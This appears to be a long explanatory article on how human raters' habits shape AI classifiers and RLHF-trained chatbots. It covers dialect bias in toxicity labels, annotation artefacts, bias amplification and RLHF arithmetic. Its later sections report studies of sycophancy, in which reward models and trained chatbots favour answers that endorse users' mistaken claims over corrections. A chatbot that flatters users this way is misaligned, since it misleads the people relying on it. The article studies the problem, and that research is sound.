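Instructions can also fail because a model has already learned a different meaning for a label. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, an article for general readers, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) give the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. In the study behind the article, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), they gave nine models posts from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic,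 hateful or offensive language.

Giving models the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent. Across all prompts that added definitions, examples or both, the models corrected 34.8 per cent of the mistakes they had made without this help, but only about 21 per cent of the mistakes they had been more than 90 per cent confident about. Models tended to do better when their own explanation of a concept was closer to the dataset's definition.

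The models did respond to definitions, though. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the models flagged fewer posts if it was narrow and more if it was broad. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent throughout, so it could not be used to detect a wrong definition. One of the wrong definitions produced slightly higher accuracy than the right ones, perhaps because the human raters hadn't followed their definitions closely either. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that people would have adapted better.

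### Where AI matches or beats human raters

An AI rater has to be compared with the people a developer could actually hire. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. That raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) is one of the broadest recent comparisons of models and human raters. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, did labelling tasks from 14 political science studies themselves and gave the same instructions to 13 models and 165 crowdworkers. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement fell to 0.28, and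 the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model in the comparison and one of the three in Kotte's audit, so Kotte's results may be a poor guide to newer models. Better instructions also helped more than in the Caltech study by Casanova and colleagues. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64.

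The students had no training or practice on the tasks, so a well-trained team might beat the models. The researchers also drafted their instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which could have made them easier for models to follow, but they got similar results with three sets of instructions from the original studies.

*Auto-Features* (2026) reports a similar result for matching descriptions of car features to a standard list. Agreement between Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and human raters was 0.68, compared with 0.64 among the humans. The comparison is rough because only 108 of the 1,301 tasks had two human raters, while the model did all of them.

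### When agreement hides a shared mistake

An AI can agree with people more often than they agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose again that 70 per cent of raters misread a piece of slang, this time as an insult. Two random raters will agree only 58 per cent of the time, which should make a developer suspicious. A model trained on the majority labels can learn to call the slang an insult every time, repeating the raters' mistake without the disagreement that might have revealed it. It will then agree with a random rater 70 per cent of the time and with itself 100 per cent of the time.

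A model that had learned the correct answer from a 70 per cent majority would produce the same figures, so high agreement between AI and human raters can't show which of the two has happened. Eckman and colleagues warn that AI raters share some human response biases, including a tendency to agree and a preference for the first option. They also point out that evaluation becomes circular if no people are involved.

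Using a second model doesn't solve the problem if both have learned the same tendencies. In the study of community conversations, the Llama model scored 0.44 against the labels of unaided crowdworkers but 0.62 against GPT-4's. The two models may have labeled the topics more accurately than the crowdworkers did, or they may have shared a different interpretation of the topics.

Disagreement between models is more informative. In the seven political science tasks where the students agreed most, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8 per cent of the time for texts on which all three students agreed, and 25 per cent of the time for texts that divided them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. This would find many of the ambiguous texts, but would miss the slang that every model had learned to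 mislabel.

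## How classifiers learn and amplify raters' habits

Some of the clearest evidence that models learn raters' habits comes from a task in which raters wrote the examples themselves. For the SNLI dataset, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that had to be true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that could not be true. Developers then trained models to tell which of these three relationships a sentence had to its caption.

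Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the raters' sentences without the captions. Nobody can know whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption they haven't seen, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34 per cent of the time. It was right 67 per cent of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 54 and 52 per cent on the two test sets, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35 per cent.

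The classifier succeeded because raters had left annotation artefacts, patterns that predict the label without bearing on the task. To write a sentence that had to be true, raters often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective like "sad". To contradict a caption, they used words such as "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out most other activities. Length also helped predict the label, since about half of the shortest sentences had to be true and half of the longest only might be true.

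Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and used "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that had to be true if the caption was. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later among the five words most typical of sentences with that label.

The five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2 per cent of them, so the classifier must have combined many small clues. The artefacts did not make any individual example wrong, which makes them hard to remove. If a developer deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign that a sentence was not a contradiction.

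To see whether stronger models used the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into easy ones, which the simple classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4 per cent on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. It probably relied on artefacts for part of its score, although the hard pairs may also be more difficult for other reasons. These models are now out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

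### Learning to recognise the writer

A habit can also belong to one rater. If a prolific rater tends to make the correct answer the longest, a model that recognises the rater's style can pick the longest answer without understanding the question. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for this effect in three datasets that raters had written. They trained the language model BERT on each dataset twice, the second time adding a code that identified each example's writer.

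| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain for CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two gains were statistically significant. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. It recognised the person who wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA well, but the main writers of MultiNLI poorly.

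The researchers then tested BERT on writers whose work it had not seen in training. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new writers than for randomly chosen questions. In the other datasets, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others. The OpenBookQA groups were small, with roughly 45 to 130 questions each, but large drops in all five are unlikely to be due to chance.

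To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the five most prolific writers in each dataset and moved up to 30 per cent of each one's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were just hard, but it barely changed in MultiNLI. The check covered only prolific writers, while the biggest drops in accuracy involved people who had written few questions, so difficulty may still explain some of those drops.

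In OpenAI's similar test with InstructGPT, reward models' accuracy dropped by only about 3 points when they predicted the choices of raters they had not been trained on. Those raters were choosing between replies, which may reveal less of a person's style than writing a question does.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

Annotation artefacts mostly mislead developers about how good a model is, but when the misleading clue is a dialect, the model can also penalise the people who speak it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They used software to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. Tweets with higher estimates were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

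The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset, tested it, and then ran it on two other collections of tweets, one with estimates of dialect and one from people who had stated their race.

| What the researchers measured | Label | African American English or Black authors | White-aligned English or White authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, out of test tweets without the label | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
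| | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Predicted share in other tweets, by dialect | Offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| | Abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Predicted share in other tweets, by author's race | Offensive | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| | Abusive | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The rates of wrongly flagged tweets show that the classifiers extended the raters' habit to tweets the raters themselves had not flagged. A flag counts as wrong here only if the raters had not given the tweet that label, so a classifier that reproduced their labels exactly would have a rate of zero, however unfair the labels were.

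The predicted shares are evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues assume but do not test. Selection may also have contributed. Collection of the "offensive" dataset started from a list of hate-speech terms, and 77 per cent of its tweets were labelled offensive. The classifier therefore had few everyday tweets from which to learn what harmless African American English looks like.

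To test whether the raters' lack of context mattered, Sap and colleagues had new MTurk workers label 1,351 of the tweets. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5 per cent of raters in the first group said that a tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1 per cent in the second and 30.1 per cent in the third. Fewer said that the tweet offended them personally (26.9, 23.2 and 18.0 per cent), and for that question only the third group differed significantly from the first.

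So part of the pattern arises during labelling, because the same tweet gets a different label when raters know more about who wrote it. The experiment can't show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the raters were White, and some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also didn't test a classifier trained on these labels, so we don't know how much better one would be.

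### What later studies found

Other studies support the basic pattern. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five classifiers tended to label African American English as abusive substantially more often than standard American English. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis* (2024) compared six well-known methods and found that most were biased, even with controls for grammar and meaning.

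Swearing partly explains why classifiers flag tweets in African American English more often. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained new classifiers on the two datasets Sap and colleagues had used. Replacing swear words in African American English tweets with milder ones cut the share the classifiers flagged by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, while the dialect's grammar made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swearing, but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words.

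Some of the blame belongs to dataset designers rather than raters. According to Harris and colleagues, one dataset's definition of offensive language covers any text containing profanity. A rater who flagged "I saw his ass yesterday" would have been following the rules, although in African American English it just means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's parent company, rated the first version 95 per cent toxic and the second 6 per cent.

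Models can learn that swearing is often harmless but still misjudge reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2021 test in which four models handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but recognised as harmless only 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. They suggest that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

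More recently, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined models that detect emotions in text. One popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of tweets in general American English and 60 per cent of those in African American English. In the African American English tweets, profanity was more closely correlated with the models' predictions and the labels of raters from outside the community than with the labels of raters within it. This is consistent with the models having learned from outsiders' labels, but doesn't prove it.

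Larger language models are also inconsistent across dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six and found that, in 15 to 53 per cent of pairs, they gave the two dialect versions of the same text different sentiment labels.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared nine AI systems with community members on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. The systems' agreement with the community members, adjusted for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. One filter, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

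Missing context probably accounts for some of these failures. The community members judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group, but WildGuard received only the text and was built to check conversations with chatbots. The general-purpose models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are also old now. Chance and Chang say their results can't establish whether the raters, the training text or something else caused the disparity.

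The evidence on whether reward models penalise African American English is mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate prompts and replies into the dialect. On average, 17 reward models then picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often, and all 17 scored the translated replies lower than the originals. But on texts by people who used the dialect, paired with human translations into mainstream English, nine models scored the African American English version higher and six scored the mainstream version higher. In both tests, the translation itself may partly explain the results.

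### Models trained on different groups of raters

A more direct way to test raters' influence is to train models on different people's ratings and compare the results. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. They then gave separate versions of seven language models extra training, one version for each group of raters, using equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

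The differences were small but fairly consistent. Models trained on women's ratings wrote replies that scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's ratings did. Scores for emotional awareness were 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'.

GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, which matters most for emotional awareness. Conservative and Black raters had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and White raters did. They may have had a different idea of emotional awareness. If so, a model that learned their idea well would score lower if GPT-4o-mini used a different standard. Each person also rated only five of the 1,761 replies, so the groups did not rate exactly the same ones.

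How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points when they used the majority rating and 4 when they used only replies on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, but using the average rating, with only one rating per reply, still reduced toxicity by 23 points. Majority voting therefore seems to have discarded useful information about how strongly people objected.

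### How a two-to-one skew becomes a near-certainty

A model can also exaggerate a skew that it has learned accurately. For *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model on imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16 per cent of the model's predictions for new photographs. The paper's summary gives women as 33 per cent more likely than men to be cooking in the data and 68 per cent more likely in the predictions, but these figures are percentage-point gaps between women's and men's shares.

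Suppose there are 300 photographs of cooks, 200 of women and 100 of men, and the cook's face is hidden in all of them. A well-trained model will estimate a two-thirds chance that each cook is a woman, which is correct. But if it has to give one answer per photograph, it will pick the more likely one and answer "woman" 300 times. It would do the same if the ratio of women to men were 51 to 49.

If the cook is clearly visible in half the photographs, 100 of women and 50 of men, the model gets those right and labels the other 150 "woman". In total it labels 250 cooks as women and 50 as men, or 83 and 17 per cent, which happens to be close to what Zhao and colleagues found. All 50 of its mistakes are men labelled as women.

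Picking the likelier answer is still the most accurate strategy. If the model guessed "woman" for a random two-thirds of the unclear photographs, it would keep the original ratio but get about 233 answers right instead of 250. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows mathematically that when categories are hard to tell apart, a slight skew can make even the best possible classifier give one label nearly every time.

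The same thing can happen with toxicity labels. If raters marked two-thirds of the tweets containing some word as offensive, and that word is the only useful information the classifier has, it will flag all of them. This may be one reason the classifiers in the dialect study flagged so many tweets that raters had not marked as offensive. Reinforcement learning can also amplify raters' preferences in chatbots, though by a different process.

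Cooking was an unusually strong case. Across all imSitu activities, the skew grew by an average of 5.0 points, and only 46 per cent of activities became more skewed. In MS COCO, the skew grew by an average of 3.6 points, and 66 per cent of objects became more skewed. Categories already more than 70 per cent male or female shifted further, by 7 to 8 points on average.

The original skew came from the photographs as well as the raters, because the photographs were taken from the web and reflect what people post there. Raters had more influence on the skew measured in MS COCO, where the researchers inferred a person's gender from whether caption writers had used the word "man" or "woman".

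Later researchers criticised how Zhao and colleagues measured amplification. According to *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), the measure mixes different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is overall. If 70 per cent of the people in a collection are men, for example, an object that appears with men only 60 per cent of the time is associated with women, but the original measure would treat it as skewed towards men. In *DPA* (2024), Tokas, Nair and Kerner add that some measures fail on balanced datasets and others can't detect when a model reduces a skew. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) counts such a reduction as negative amplification, so a score of zero means only that the predictions are as skewed as the labels.

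### Why ordinary tests miss these problems

Developers usually look first at a classifier's overall accuracy on set-aside test items. The "offensive" classifier in the dialect study correctly labelled 94.3 per cent of test tweets in African American English and 87.5 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Judged by accuracy alone, it served speakers of African American English better, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of their tweets that raters had not called offensive.

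A classifier can have high overall accuracy on African American English tweets and still wrongly flag many that raters passed, if raters labelled most of the tweets as offensive. Suppose they labelled 950 of 1,000 tweets offensive. A classifier that flags all 950, along with 23 of the other 50, is right 97.7 per cent of the time overall but wrong about 46 per cent of the tweets that raters passed.

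Developers can find this kind of error with their existing test set by counting mistakes separately for each group and label. They can also detect amplification by comparing the ratios in the test labels with the ratios in the predictions. Neither method reveals mistakes that raters made in both the training and test labels.

Suppose raters wrongly flag 100 of the 1,000 harmless posts in a test set because of a dialect word, and make the same mistake in the training data. A model that has learned their habit can score 100 per cent on the test, while one that correctly passes all 1,000 posts will score 90 per cent, so a developer comparing the scores would choose the worse model. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) makes the same point about models that rely on annotation artefacts.

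Geva and colleagues recommend using different raters for the training and test sets. This would expose one writer's personal style, but not a habit that all raters picked up from the instructions. Everyone who read the SNLI guidelines saw the same example about dogs in a field, so new raters would also need new guidelines.

Testing a classifier on posts from a different culture can expose assumptions that all the original raters shared. Cui and colleagues describe a 2023 study of hate-speech classifiers trained on American English. When tested on posts translated from languages such as Korean and Arabic, the classifiers scored up to 42 per cent lower and missed up to four times as much hate speech. Cui and colleagues blame the cultural assumptions in the original labels, but translation errors could have caused some of the drop.

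## How preference ratings shape the behaviour of chatbots

A classifier exaggerates a skew because it has to pick one label per item and picks the more likely one. A chatbot trained by RLHF can exaggerate its raters' tastes because training keeps raising the probability of whatever the reward model scores higher. Two short formulas give the size of this effect under ideal conditions.

### How a 60 per cent preference becomes 98 per cent of answers

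The Bradley–Terry model, which turns raters' choices into scores, is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = r(A) − r(B)

The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the replies' scores. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF that adding the same amount to every score would leave these choices unchanged.

A reward model is only an estimate of what raters like, so developers don't let the chatbot chase high scores without limit. They add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one trained on example answers. For each request, training tries to maximise

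average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Beta (β) sets how heavily the penalty counts. The best possible solution is

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

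Suppose raters favour agreeable answers by 0.4 in log-odds, so that they choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but less agreeable one about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the starting model gives agreeable answers half the time and that β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, and the share of agreeable answers rises to 98 per cent. The table gives the result for other values.

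| β | Starting share 50% | Starting share 10% | Starting share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

If β is 1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, it learns to reproduce the raters' 60–40 split. With a smaller β, which weakens the penalty, it gives the majority's preferred answer well over 60% of the time.

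The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 0.4 gap exactly, that the gap is the same for every pair, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and training stops before the optimum. The values of 0.4 and 0.1 are illustrations, not measurements of any company's system.

It also assumes that the answers are equally good in every other way, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If raters favour accuracy by 1.0 in log-odds, an agreeable but wrong answer scores 0.6 below an accurate one. With β at 0.1, its share falls from a half to about one in 400. RLHF therefore amplifies raters' good judgement as much as their bad preferences, and a mild preference does most harm when raters see no other difference between the answers.

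Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. In the notation used here, the change in the share of agreeable answers is

Cov(agreement, exp(reward/β)) ÷ average of exp(reward/β)

This has the same form as the bias formula for a sample with missing labels, with exp(reward/β) in place of the inclusion probability. Training "selects" answers from the starting model much as reluctant raters select which posts to label, and the selection skews the result whenever it correlates with the quantity being measured.

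The formula also implies that training can't amplify an answer that the starting model never gives, but a rare answer can still become common. In the table, an answer's share grows from 1 per cent to 36 per cent when β is 0.1.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on raters' choices, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is derived from the same optimum, so in the ideal case the same arithmetic applies.

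### What a rating measures

All of this treats a rating as evidence of a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings. They distinguish four kinds of response, ranging from no information about the rater's values to a good deal:

- A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no opinion but has to click something.
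- A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or a misreading.
- A constructed preference is a view the rater puts together on the spot, from whatever happens to stand out.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

Researchers checked whether people rated similar items consistently in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

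PRISM also contained 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to identical replies to identical prompts. One person rated a chatbot's standard response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These cases were picked for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also took some judgement about what a person could reasonably have an opinion on.

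In PluriHarms, the wording of a request affected its ratings. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Across the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. With so few pairs, the figure could be quite different for other subjects.

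In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their errors leaned in one direction and did not largely cancel out. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

This large effect doesn't establish that the new verdicts were better. Removing any raters from a small panel will flip some close votes. A person who gives every dangerous prompt 100 will also look perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. This alone could link consistency with severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so screening at recruitment probably wouldn't prevent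 it.

Consistency checks can also miss differences in how raters interpret the rating criteria. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can rate consistently while judging a different quality.

Random ratings weaken whatever preference the other raters have. If half of all raters choose at random, a 60 per cent preference for agreeable answers shrinks to 55 per cent, and the share of agreeable answers in the worked example falls from 98 to 88 per cent. Random ratings don't solve the problem, because they weaken the raters' preference for accuracy in the same way.

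### The hypothesis that distress changes ratings

Working conditions might also affect a rater's judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and adding more raters like them wouldn't cancel the shift.

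A small shift in ratings could cause a larger shift in a chatbot's replies. If a fifth of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive reply, an even split in ratings becomes 53 to 47 in that reply's favour. That raises its reward by about 0.12 relative to the alternative. If the model initially gives each reply half the time, and β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, supportive replies would make up 77 per cent of the output after training.

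Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than the number of raters suggests. For groups of 200 raters whose ratings have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard survey formula divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. A thousand raters would then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these numbers for illustration. Their paper proposes an audit and reports no measurements of raters' moods, working conditions or choices. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot replies.

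The proposed pilot study wouldn't fill that gap. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three versions of one open model from successive stages of training, and measure features of the replies, such as how early they offer comfort. This could test whether the measures are reliable, but not whether strained raters caused any pattern, particularly because an AI judge supplied preference ratings for that model. Testing the central prediction, that raters' preference for unconditional support grows with their exposure to distressing content, would require records that only the companies hold.

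### Agreement with the user

Researchers have better evidence about raters' particular tastes, and have most studied the taste for replies that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed preference data that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots helpful. They had a language model describe the replies by features such as truthfulness, then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies.

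However, agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalysed the same Anthropic data and two other collections, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The replies that raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore don't seem to reward flattery in general, though they may on certain subjects or under certain instructions.

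Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and had the models score them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

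They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured endorsement, and less likely on the others, as the theory predicts.

The experiment is good evidence that a biased reward leads to biased answers. It is weaker evidence that raters caused the bias, because a reward model may also score the wrong answer higher if it lacks the information to identify the right one. And on most of the questions, the reward models scored the correction higher.

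Even if raters clearly prefer agreeable answers overall, training isn't guaranteed to make them more common. According to Shapira and colleagues, whether light training makes them more or less common depends on the raters' average log-odds, which gives a lot of weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so light training would make agreeable answers a little rarer. Heavy training is less predictable, because a few sycophantic answers with exceptionally high scores can come to dominate.

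Raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive reply kinder, or because they share the user's misconception and take a correction for an error. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they haven't tested this.

### Familiar phrasing

Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply for correctness and overall helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each reply was by calculating how probable its wording was according to a language model that had not yet been trained on human preferences.

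Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so this tendency is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In theory, such a taste makes a chatbot repetitive. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, then among equally good answers the RLHF optimum becomes

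new probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a model produces one of three equally funny jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If γ is 2, the probabilities become 66, 24 and 11 per cent. If γ is 5, they become 92, 7 and 1 per cent, and users will get the same joke almost every time. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

The measured weights can't go directly into that formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Two replies with the same correctness rating can also differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a reasonable preference for text that is easier to read.

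Chatbots can still give less common answers after training. When Zhang and colleagues asked chatbots for several responses with a probability attached to each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for a single response.

Later work suggests that raters' preference for familiar text only partly explains the loss of variety in chatbots' output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on output diversity, reports that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to imitate. It also cites a comparison in which some models lost most of their variety while learning from example answers, before any preference training, and others lost it during DPO.

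Stock phrases can also come from the training examples rather than from ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

### Favoured words

Chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters are responsible. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after, and compared the words in the continuations.

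"Underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the earlier version's text to 124.9 in the later version's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced" is more than eighty-fold, but the word appeared only about once in the earlier version's text, which was 2.3 million words long. The later version had also had other training, including practice at following instructions, so the comparison alone can't show that ratings caused the change.

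Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that used many of the favoured words and one that used few. They recruited 400 Prolific workers from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters there, and asked each to choose between the versions in 20 pairs. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they kept 4,039 choices. Workers chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

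The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their other analysis, which allows for differences between people and between abstracts, gives the same 52.4 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. They report that figure as significant because they compared it with zero. It is not significantly different from 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance.

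A real preference of 52.4 per cent could still matter after training, because in the idealised calculation with β at 0.1 it would raise the share of wordier versions from 50 to 72 per cent. It couldn't explain an eighty-fold increase in a single word, which would take a preference of about 61 per cent. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time, so they seem if anything to have disliked the word that had increased most.

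The experiment is therefore suggestive at best. Juzek and Ward can't tell whether any preference comes from raters' age, their variety of English or the task itself. People who skim an unfamiliar abstract may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, while a specialist with more time might choose differently.

### Errors that raters don't notice

Skimming does more harm when one of the answers is wrong. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong but better-written one. A rater who spots the error always picks the correct answer, and one who misses it picks the better-written answer 60 per cent of the time. Training then makes correct answers more common only if raters spot more than one error in six. If they spot 30 per cent of errors, the correct answer wins 58 per cent of comparisons. With β at 0.1 and a chatbot that starts out giving both answers equally often, 96 per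 cent of its answers are correct after training. If raters spot only 10 per cent of errors, the correct answer wins 46 per cent of comparisons, and only 17 per cent of the chatbot's answers are correct after training.

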